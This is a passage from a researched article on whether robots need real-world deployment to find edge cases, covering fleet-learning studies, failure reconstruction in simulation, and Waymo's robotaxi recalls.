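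A recording also doesn't change in response to the policy's actions. If a driver braked for a mattress on the highway, the video doesn't show what would have happened if the car had swerved instead. Developers need a simulator or a test track to find out.

### What people's recordings leave out

People don't make the same mistakes as robots. The cheap motors on the robots that Gupta and colleagues built often closed the gripper slightly to one side of the model's target. The size and direction of the error varied from robot to robot, and the researchers had to correct for this in their data. A robot with the same motors that was trained on clean human demonstrations would still miss slightly, but it would have no examples of what to do next.

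Human recordings include some recoveries, because people fumble too. Figure's robots stepped back to try again from a better position and walked around a bed to fix a badly placed corner, and the company credits its human videos for this behavior. But a person who feels a glass slipping tightens their grip before anything is visible on camera, so the video may show neither the mistake nor the correction.

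The same goes for contact forces in general. Video shows fingers around a glass but not how hard they press. Figure gives its robots touch sensors and palm cameras for delicate jobs such as picking out a single pill, and phones can't record comparable data. Sensor gloves can measure pressure, but skin and rubber grip differently, so a force that suits a hand may be wrong for a robot. Hand-held grippers avoid this difference if they have the same fingertips as the robot, though they still need sensors to measure force.

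Phone video can also miss faults in a robot's sensors. DexNet, an established grasping model, had succeeded about 90 percent of the time at picking objects from a bin in a laboratory, but only 29 percent of the time in the three homes where Gupta and colleagues tested their robot. They attribute the low rate to sunlight, which disturbed the robot's inexpensive depth camera. Phone video of the same rooms would have looked normal, but someone could have discovered the problem by carrying the depth camera through them without the rest of the robot.

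Recording devices also miss some cases. The hand-held gripper tracks its position using camera images, which is difficult in places with little visible texture, such as a room with bare white walls. At most 2 percent of demonstrations were unusable when people recorded 32 objects in one place, compared with 11 to 13 percent when they recorded one object in 32 places. The losses probably came mostly from certain kinds of room, which the training data would then cover least.

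People's recordings also can't show how others react to a robot. A toddler who ignores a parent making the bed may try to climb onto a humanoid doing the same job. An adult may reach into its gripper to help, and a dog may attack it. To learn about these reactions, developers have to put a robot in the room, but a person can control it remotely. Market Business News reports that 1X plans to offer this as a service for its household robot NEO, with owners able to schedule an expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

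Each way of collecting data includes a different amount of the robot:

| What the data can show | Phone or wearable camera | Hand-held gripper with the robot's sensors | Remotely controlled robot | Robot running its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar places and objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor faults | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Contact forces | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| People's reactions to a robot | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
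| The policy's own mistakes | No | No | No | Yes |

Laboratory tests can reveal some of a policy's own mistakes, but they will miss those that happen only in unusual homes, and no amount of human video can show how common these are. To find out how much they matter, researchers could collect equal amounts of data in the same 30 homes from people using hand-held grippers and from robots running their own policies, then compare the policies trained on each dataset in 30 other homes. The experiments with home robots, hand-held grippers and Index video each varied something other than whether people or robots collected the data.

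## Robots that learn from their own operation

Developers can record the mistakes a robot makes under its current policy and use them to improve that policy. Suppose a robot packs phones into boxes. Its developers run the policy and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. If the robot is about to crush a box, an operator can take over by remote control. The developers then retrain the policy on the new recordings, deploy the updated version and repeat the process.

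The policy can imitate its own successes directly. An operator's correction is also easy to use, since it shows what to do from a bad position that the policy reached by itself, as in DAgger. Failures are harder to use because a robot shouldn't imitate them, and a label at the end of a three-minute attempt doesn't show which movement went wrong. The survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends that developers check the quality of new data before training on it and keep a full record of each attempt, including the policy version, the starting scene, the commands after safety filtering and the reason the attempt ended.

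### Four hours with 16 robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Four of the robots restocked groceries, which included opening a freezer and moving misplaced products. The other 12 brewed tea, made juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, and each attempt at these jobs took three to five minutes. All 16 shared one policy, which the team had built from π0.5.

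To learn from failures as well as successes, the method estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), roughly the chance that an attempt will eventually succeed if the robot makes the movements *a* in the situation *s*. It then shifts the policy toward movements with higher estimates:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The constant λ controls the size of the shift. If λ is 0.2, movements with an estimated 90 percent chance of success become about seven times more likely relative to movements with a 50 percent chance. The formula includes the old policy, so movements that policy almost never makes remain rare unless their estimated chances of success are much higher. The method is therefore better at helping a robot choose among things it can already do than at helping it find a response to an unfamiliar problem.

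The team started with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were human demonstrations and 128 hours came from earlier policies. In the remaining 188 hours, people had deliberately guided the robots into failures and edge cases. The 16 robots then worked for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours. Wang and colleagues compared the result with policies trained in other ways:

| Training method | New robot operation | Grocery tasks | Longer tasks |
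|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger (operators take over when needed) | About 60 hours | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP (another way to learn from outcomes) | About 120 hours | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, old recordings only | None | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, complete | About 60 hours | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average over all eight tasks was 0.95, which Wang and colleagues describe as a 95 percent success rate. That is accurate for the grocery tasks, but each step of the longer tasks is scored 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot finished every job but needed a retry on 18 percent of the steps, or that it failed 9 percent of the steps outright. If those failures were independent, the robot would get through a six-step job without a failed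 step only 57 percent of the time.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of the new operation alone, which raised the average from 0.88 to 0.95. The old recordings already included runs of earlier policies, so this gain reflects 60 more hours of operation, not the full effect of robot operation. New operation also helps little without a good way to learn from it. HG-DAgger and RECAP had at least as much of it, yet they averaged less than the version of Learning while Deploying that had none. One reason may be that Learning while Deploying estimates the whole range of results that a situation can lead to, so rare successes don't disappear into an average. When the team replaced this range with a single number, the new operation raised the average only from 0.84 to 0.88.

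### Ninety-six robots at one site

*Learning while Deploying* required operators to stand by to correct the robots, which becomes expensive with a large fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without corrections. After the initial training, people only watched for safety, marked attempts as successes or failures, and reset the scene. The researchers call this Collective Experience Learning.

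When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the failure. It searches every robot's successful attempts for passages that look similar, comparing both the camera images and the positions of the joints. If *z*<sub>*i*</sub> describes frame *i* of the failed clip and *z*′<sub>*j*</sub> describes frame *j* of a successful attempt, the difference between them is

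$$c=\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left\lVert z_i-z'_{p_i}\right\rVert$$

Here *M* is the number of frames in the failed clip, and *p* pairs each of them with a frame of the successful attempt. From one failed frame to the next, the pairing moves forward one or two frames in the successful attempt, so it can match a robot that made the same movement at as little as half the speed. The system typically picks the ten closest passages, adds one second of recording before and after each, and trains on them more often than on other recordings. If one robot fumbles a charger, for example, the system trains the policy more often on recordings of robots that placed the charger from a similar position. This can't help much if no robot has succeeded from a similar position.

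The robots were a newer AgiBot model and worked on five tabletop tasks. The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had not contributed any data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 percent | 99.2 percent |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8 percent | 98.3 percent |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 percent | 97.5 percent |
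| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 percent | 93.3 percent |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 percent | 98.3 percent |

The average failure rate fell from 19.0 to 2.7 percent. The drop from two failures to one with flowers could easily be luck, but the other improvements are too large for that. The results on the two test robots show that the policy hadn't merely adapted to the quirks of the machines it trained on, though they were the same model of robot and did the same tasks.

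The "before" column is the right baseline for what the robots gained from operating without corrections. But those starting policies had already learned from operating with corrections, which had raised average success from 36.3 to 81.0 percent, so human help during operation accounted for most of the total improvement. Human help was less useful as a model of good performance. Six people remotely controlling the same kind of robot succeeded in only 75 percent of their attempts to package a phone, so by the end the robots' own successes were probably better examples than an operator could have provided.

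Additional operation sometimes made the policies worse. Training with eight robots lowered the success rate for both the stool and the phone packaging. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the likely reason is that a small fleet's successes don't cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packaging rose to 86.7 percent, but it fell to 64.2 percent when the researchers switched off the search for similar successes and trained evenly on all successes.

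### More practice, few surprises

Neither fleet had much chance to encounter anything unexpected. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, all the training robots were at one data-collection site, where operators put the same kinds of objects back after every attempt. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their robots operated in working shops or at a test site. They varied the products, clutter, shelf layouts and instructions in their tests, but each robot performed only its assigned tasks.

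The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in less than seven working hours. An event that occurs on average once in 10,000 attempts had a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once. This only applies to events that could have happened at the site. A robot that packages phones there might encounter a badly molded box, but not a toddler reaching for the phone. Both studies are good evidence that a robot's own experience can fix known weaknesses. They provide little evidence about how well robots find new kinds of failure, because they measured only success at the assigned tasks.

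The remaining failure rates are also uncertain. The phone-packaging policy failed in 2 of its 120 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate between 0.5 and 5.9 percent. Showing that it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The thousands of training attempts don't count toward that total, because the policy was changing during them.

However, the large run exposed unplanned equipment failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* lists 30 faults on 22 of the 96 robots, 19 of them in computers or networks and 9 in hardware such as joints and batteries. Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other because a computer ran out of memory. Another lost contact with the motion sensor in its base. Varying the position of a simulated phone would never have revealed these problems. The researchers needed many physical robots working at once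 to find them, though they didn't need customers.

### Robots that choose what to try

A robot that explores can go beyond its assigned tasks. In AutoRT, a system that Ahn and colleagues described in 2024, one AI model described what a robot saw as it roamed an office, and another suggested tasks to do there. The system then checked the suggestions against a "robot constitution", a set of rules about safety and the robot's physical abilities. An existing policy or a human operator carried out the tasks that passed.

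The check rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people had to oversee the robots, according to another survey, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). If one proposal in 1,000 were unsafe and the check missed the same share of them, a fleet that worked through 100,000 proposals without supervision would attempt about 45 unsafe tasks. Asking for more unusual tasks would presumably raise that number, although unusual tasks are the reason to explore.

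Exploring robots also need to detect whether they succeeded and reset the scene for another attempt. RoboCat, an earlier system, learned to do both for some tasks. For example, after inserting a gear, it could practice removing it, which reset the scene. Few household jobs can be reversed this easily. The survey gives washing a cup as an example of a task with no simple check or reset. A camera may not show whether the cup is clean, and someone has to dirty it again before the next attempt.

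Variety can also come from a robot's workplace. In 2023, Herzog, Rao and colleagues had a fleet of wheeled robots with arms sort waste in office buildings, which Wang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning for a single task. The bins held whatever people in the offices threw away, so the robots didn't have to choose unusual objects.

*PlayWorld* (2026) resembles AutoRT. A model uses the robot's camera image to generate ways to interact with the objects in view, and a policy tries them, sometimes overnight. The recordings then train a world model. They can include events that are rare in human demonstrations, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper, so developers can use the world model to search for failures it could not represent before. But the robot can play only with the objects in front of it, so the world model still won't include spilled milk, for example, unless someone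 puts milk within the robot's reach.

Like the waste-sorting robots, Scanford, the robot in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), did a real job. It took inventory at a library for two weeks, and its pictures of the shelves helped improve the AI models it relied on. Every shelf holds different books, so the job can provide varied images even though the robot's movements are repetitive. It provides much less variety in physical contact, which simulators reproduce least accurately.

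In some tasks, a few additional human demonstrations helped robots more than many autonomous attempts, according to a 2025 study by Mirchandani and colleagues cited in *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*.

### Rebuilding a failure in simulation

Once a real robot fails, its developers may not need more real attempts to fix the problem. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned a physical robot arm's failures into simulated practice scenes. An AI model watches the video of a failed attempt and identifies the earliest visible mistake and its likely cause. The arm then photographs the objects from several sides with its wrist camera. Software turns the photos into 3D models and places them in a virtual copy of the workspace, which a person recorded once with a phone.

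The system varies only the conditions it classifies as relevant to the failure. For example, if the robot failed because a drawer was at an unfamiliar angle, the simulator varies the angle but not the lighting. The system adapts movements from earlier successes to the new scenes, and the policy trains on these adapted movements together with the original real data. Finally, the policy trains by trial and error in 256 simulated scenes at once.

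Yu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives, allowing an hour to prepare the data for each. In one, people spent the hour demonstrating the tasks under the conditions in which the robot had failed. The other also used simulation, but varied the scenes broadly without diagnosing the failures. The tests covered four tabletop tasks with 20 real trials each:

| Method | Familiar conditions | Conditions that had caused failures |
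|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5 percent | 26.25 percent |
| One hour of new demonstrations | 91.25 percent | 71.25 percent |
| Simulation with broad variation | 87.5 percent | 77.5 percent |
| F4R | 93.75 percent | 90.0 percent |

Under the conditions that had caused failures, F4R succeeded in 72 of 80 trials and the policy with new demonstrations in 57, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favors F4R because the hour covers preparing the data but not the computing time for training. F4R used 50 minutes to build the scenes and 10 minutes to collect simulated experience. With 256 scenes running at normal speed, those 10 minutes would amount to about 43 hours of practice.

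The comparison with broad variation is more informative about the role of real-world operation. Both methods used simulation and the same training budget, but only F4R used real failures to choose the scenes, and it did 12.5 percentage points better. With 80 trials per method, that difference is less certain. If it holds up, the real failures were valuable because they showed which scenes to train on.

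However, the altered conditions included object layouts, lighting, backgrounds and clutter, which any developer could have listed in advance. The real failures showed which of these mattered to this policy, but a focused search in simulation might have shown the same thing. F4R is strong evidence that developers can fix many failures in simulation, but it doesn't show that they needed real operation to find them.

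The method also depends on a correct diagnosis, because otherwise the policy will practice for the wrong problem. In a separate test with 80 recordings, the AI model correctly identified both the stage and the cause of the failure in 69 cases, and in 74 after a second attempt. The six cases it still got wrong all involved a slight shift of the camera or a change in the light, which are easy for a person to overlook too.

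Practice alone helped little. When the researchers used trial and error without the adapted movements, success under the difficult conditions rose only from 26.25 to 32.5 percent. The policy succeeded so rarely in those scenes that it had almost nothing to learn from. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would face the same difficulty in a truly unfamiliar situation, because their training depends on successes in similar situations. In either case, someone may have to demonstrate a solution first.

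Returning the improved policy to the real robot still helped. In bowl stacking, success rose from 30 to 80 percent after one round, 90 percent after a second and 95 percent after a third, with each later round based on the failures that remained. The simulator could not have replaced these checks, because simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.76 across 24 policies, which is good enough for choosing what to practice but too loose for predicting how often the robot will fail. The tests mostly involved solid objects such as cups and blocks, so it is also unclear how well the method would work for soft objects such as a wet sponge.

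### Do working robots meet anything new?

All these methods need failures to learn from. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton argues that deployed robots provide too few. To be useful, a robot typically has to succeed in at least 97 to 99.9 percent of its attempts. The easiest way to reach that rate is to restrict the job, for example by always presenting the same part in the same position. The robot then seldom encounters anything new, and what it learns is of little help with the next job.

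Paxton gives the example of a robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi that inserts nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in about four months. In every 1,000 attempts, it therefore went from 98 failures to 20, which left its developers with a fifth as many examples for the next improvement. If a robot makes *r* attempts per hour and succeeds in a share *s* of them, and a share *q* of its failures are of a new kind, the average time between new kinds of failure is

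$$T=\frac{1}{r\,(1-s)\,q}$$

Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts per hour and 1 in 100 of its failures is of a new kind. At a success rate of 90 percent, it encounters a new kind of failure about every 17 hours, and at 99.9 percent, about every 1,700 hours.

Paxton adds that even when a working robot fails, it is an inefficient way to study the failure, because developers never explore it fully. He makes exceptions for self-driving cars, where a single task is valuable enough to justify endless data collection, and for homes, which keep presenting new situations. But he points out that millions of miles of driving data alone did not give Tesla a fully autonomous robotaxi. In homes, companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics can have a person take over remotely when a robot gets stuck, which he considers a painfully difficult way to collect the right data. He still expects the problem to shrink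 as the number of robots grows, if they do interesting things and their developers share the data.

Companies that already operate robots see more value in learning from operation. Wulfmeier argues in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that "the long tail only reveals itself in production" and that the last stretch to 99.9 percent reliability depends on deployment. He is chief scientist at Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also writes that the approach is unsuitable for a brand-new startup.

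He still identifies a weakness in Paxton's argument. A customer needs the whole system to be reliable, but the learned policy inside it can be much less reliable. Nomagic uses conventional software to catch its policies' failures. If a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time and the software recovers from 99 percent of its failures, the customer sees a success rate of 99.9 percent, while the developers still get 100 policy failures from every 1,000 attempts. The *s* in the formula is then the policy's success rate, not the whole system's. This works only if the software detects the failure before any damage occurs, which is easier with a dropped parcel than with a broken glass.

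Nomagic reports that it has collected millions of real edge cases and that one of its vision-language-action models is resolving some of them at a paying customer's site. It gives no success rates, so readers can't judge how much the model has learned from these cases. Børnich at 1X, who also has a product to sell, makes the corresponding argument for homes. Paxton largely agrees, since a larger share of the failures in homes should be of a new kind.

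The experiments support Paxton's claim that reliable robots learn slowly from their own work. In *Learning while Deploying*, the new operation raised scores on the longer tasks from 0.79 to 0.91, but on the grocery tasks only from 0.97 to 0.99. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone charging improved by 37.5 percentage points and flower arranging by less than 1. The policies that improved most had started out too unreliable for most customers. No policy in either study demonstrated 99.9 percent reliability, so the final gains in reliability, which matter most to Wulfmeier, remain untested.

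A large fleet can shorten the wait considerably, though. The 96 robots gained 19 percentage points in one working day, whereas Xiaomi's robot took four months to gain about 8. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the result fits Paxton's expectation that more robots will help.

F4R weakens part of each argument. It can turn one real failure into many simulated variations, so developers don't have to wait for the robot to fail in the same way again, contrary to what Paxton's point about inefficiency assumes. F4R also fixed real failures by training in simulation, so Nomagic's claim that any solution "has to live inside deployment" doesn't follow from its premise that nobody can predict the edge cases. Wulfmeier himself lists targeted simulation among the ways to repair a policy.

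Researchers still disagree about how often working robots encounter failures that nobody would have found otherwise. Nomagic could help answer this by sorting its collection of edge cases by type. The share of cases whose type occurred only once would give a Good–Turing estimate of how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. The company could then check how many of the types had already appeared in a simulator or a few weeks of supervised tests. If most had, Paxton's doubts would look justified even for a busy warehouse.

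## What deployed fleets have revealed

Nomagic keeps its edge cases private, but operators of driverless cars in the United States have to disclose some of theirs. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Waymo has issued eight recalls since 2024, and they are probably the best public record of how a large fleet of robots fails at work. Its cars carry passengers without a human driver in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

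Robotaxi recalls rarely require taking the cars to a garage. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can update their software remotely or narrow their operational design domain, for instance by keeping them off freeways. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every car that ran the faulty software, whether or not it made the mistake.

### Eight recalls

The first three recalls concerned things the cars might hit. One was about a towed vehicle whose movement the software might predict wrongly and another was about poles, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The third, in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars that could run into roadway barriers, as NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) records. It followed a series of minor crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless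 cars*. The five recalls since then have mostly concerned traffic rules and judgment:

| Recall | What the cars did | Known events | What revealed it | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 12 citations | Waymo's monitoring, police, schools and television | 3,067 | Software update |
| April 2026 | Drove into floodwater on a faster road | 1 | An incident with an empty car | 3,791 | Limits on when and where the cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
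| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 | Incidents in driverless operation | 3,871 | Software update and better avoidance of planned closures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | Incidents in driverless operation | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
| November 2026 | Drove on against a police officer's signal | 1 | A collision | 4,488 | Software update |

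The figures through June come from three Waymo filings, *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025) on school buses, 26E026 (2026) on floods and 26E035 (2026) on construction zones. The November figures come from two press summaries of Waymo's filings, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

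### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more cars did the same on April 19. The company's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo introduced measures to help the cars recognize closures.

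These measures did not solve the problem. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one such drive in May to CBS San Francisco. He could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance when the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighborhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

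Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began installing new software on June 16. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and slowed any car that detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote staff help more when a car entered one anyway.

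The recall report dates the return to freeways from June 25, earlier than press accounts do. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives July 29 for Phoenix, the first city. The later dates may refer to public rides, but the recall report is the better source for when the cars returned.

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. According to Tiền Phong, the cars failed to recognize lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its restrictions on November 6, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone on November 9. By November 11 the whole fleet was under an interim remedy, which according to Rivers was simply to stop freeway trips.

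On the same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass highway police on Interstate 280. According to Freedom Bunker, the police were holding back traffic so that someone could clear debris, and several officers had to block the car with their cruisers. When the order became public on November 17, Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too. The order has no end date, and to get it lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

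Potter dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, while the recall filing lists three cars entering a work zone on November 9. Both dates can be right if two groups of three cars entered work zones four days apart. The earlier group would then be among the first eight events. The filing's total is 11 in either case.

Waymo knew about the problem from April and tried to fix it three times, with measures in April, new software in June and restrictions in early November. Deployment had revealed the problem, but more incursions followed each attempt, even though the company had recordings, engineers and direct control over every car.

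One likely reason is that lanes and roads can be closed in several ways. A sign can close a ramp, cones can close a lane, and a moving line of patrol cars can close a whole freeway. Software that has learned to stay out of lanes closed by cones may still drive past a sign closing a ramp. Waymo attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

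The June update may still have helped. Waymo recorded 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Between those periods, the fleet grew and freeway service expanded to Austin, so a similar number of events probably represents a lower rate per mile. The size of the drop depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they passed in each period, but the June recall report includes neither figure.

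These events were also far from independent. All 13 incursions in the spring happened on three days: one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. As with the homes in Figure's test, the relevant sample is therefore the number of different closures the fleet has passed, not the number of times a car has passed one. A month without incursions could mean that the software was good, or only that no crew had set out its cones in a way that the software mishandled.

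### A failure that an update created

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In late 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove on while children could still be crossing.

Waymo traced this to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to make room. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first event Waymo knows of happened on September 22.

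According to Waymo's own account, the update caused this failure, although the older features were also necessary for it. Each part was sensible on its own. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes this kind of interaction between subsystems, and the failure also illustrates Koopman's objection to counting old miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), but those miles could not have shown how the August release would treat a school bus.

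The faulty release may not explain every case. Atlanta's public schools reported six violations "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened in May must have had another cause, because the release did not exist yet.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the September 22 event. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. Meanwhile, people outside the company were discovering the problem. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. By December 5, the Austin and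 Atlanta districts had counted 26 violations between them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

The 12 citations fell between September 25 and November 14. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA gave for the fleet, the cars drove about 14 million miles in that period, or roughly 1.2 million per citation. At that rate, a test fleet would have had to drive about 3.5 million miles before the release for a 95 percent chance of at least one such event. Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than two weeks while carrying customers on public streets. A simulator needs far fewer miles because it can skip driving that involves no school bus.

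Waymo decided on October 30 to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. After what it called "successful validation", it updated the cars in stages between November 5 and 17. Officials in Austin counted at least five violations after Waymo had told them of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

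That explanation cannot account for what happened later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fleet received it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. A later update may well have fixed what the first one did not. But school buses hardly run in the summer, so the eight months without a citation are weaker evidence of a fix than eight months of regular school bus service would be.

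### Noticing the hazard and driving on

The flood recall followed a single event. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. That day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Cars still entered flooded streets, which led the company to pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May, CBS News reported.

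The police-signal recall was also based on one event, a collision in May 2026. The car correctly stopped at the command of an officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, the software had recognized the order to stop but did not retain it while the officer was out of sight.

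In these two cases, as with the school buses, the car had detected what mattered. It slowed for the water, and it stopped for the officer and often for the bus. More photographs of floods or buses in the training data would probably have changed little, because the software made its mistake in the seconds afterward, when it decided what to do next. A simulator can test such decisions, and it would not have needed to be especially realistic for these cases. The school-bus test, for example, only has to check whether the car moves while the stop arm is out, which hardly depends on the physics of tires. Many of the bugs in ArduPilot and in LAAS's Mana robot were also of this kind.

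### Could Waymo have found these failures earlier?

The recalls seem to show that robots have to operate in real environments to find some edge cases. Waymo has tested its software for years and has a world model that can simulate an elephant on a suburban street. Yet its fleet still drove into construction zones and floodwater, and these failures were discovered in real traffic.

But engineers don't need a fleet to learn that roads have construction zones, school buses and floods, because a driving instructor could tell them. The police maneuver on Interstate 280, called a "traffic break", is less obvious. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, and that he was confused the first time he saw one. He slowed down anyway, because a police car was swerving across the lanes with its lights on, which clearly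 meant he shouldn't pass. California's highway police could have described the maneuver to Waymo's engineers long before the cars reached a freeway.

An obvious hazard may still produce an unexpected failure. Few people would have guessed that a car might pass a school bus out of something like politeness, but testers did not have to guess the mechanism to find the failure. They only had to simulate many stops of different lengths, with other traffic around, and check that the car waited until the bus turned off its lights. The difficulty would have been running enough variations. Twenty simulated stops would almost certainly have revealed a failure that occurred in one stop out of five, but a few thousand could easily have missed one that occurred in one out of 100,000. Waymo's filing gives the number of citations but not the number of buses for which its cars waited correctly, so the actual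 failure rate is unknown.

Waymo's test records from before the August release could settle the matter for the school-bus case:

| What the records might contain | What would follow |
|---|---|
| No simulated stops for a school bus, or very few | Developers could probably have found the failure in advance and did not look |
| Many varied stops, in all of which the car waited | The simulation missed a real failure, which strengthens the case for real operation |
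| Some stops in which the car moved off | The tests found the failure, and the company misjudged or overlooked the result |

The recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones describe no such tests. An experiment could partly replace the missing records. Waymo could give the August 2025 software to testers who have not heard about the school buses, let them use only the simulator and scenarios of that time, and see whether they find the problem within a few weeks. It could do the same for the software behind each of the other recalls. This would give a direct but rough estimate of the share of deployment failures that a good search can find beforehand. Even if the testers found all eight problems, the true share could be as low as 69 percent at 95 percent confidence.

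Failures that came after a fix are harder to blame on engineers not having imagined the hazard. By November 2025, Waymo's engineers knew exactly which calculation made the cars drive past school buses, and their correction had passed validation. By June 2026, they knew that construction zones were a problem and had 13 recorded examples. Both problems continued anyway. Testing either left out important variations of these known hazards or included them without reproducing what happened on the road.

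This is reasonably good evidence that developers need real-world operation to check whether a fix has worked, and weaker evidence that they needed it to find the failures. Waymo found the failures on the road but hasn't shown that it couldn't have found them elsewhere.

### Miles driven and crashes avoided

Any fleet looks bad when its failures are listed without the distance it has driven. Waymo counted 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, and its cars now make more than half a million trips a week.

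The company computes its own comparisons with human drivers. In late 2025 it claimed that, in the cities where it operates, it had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. By November 2026, according to Potter, it claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

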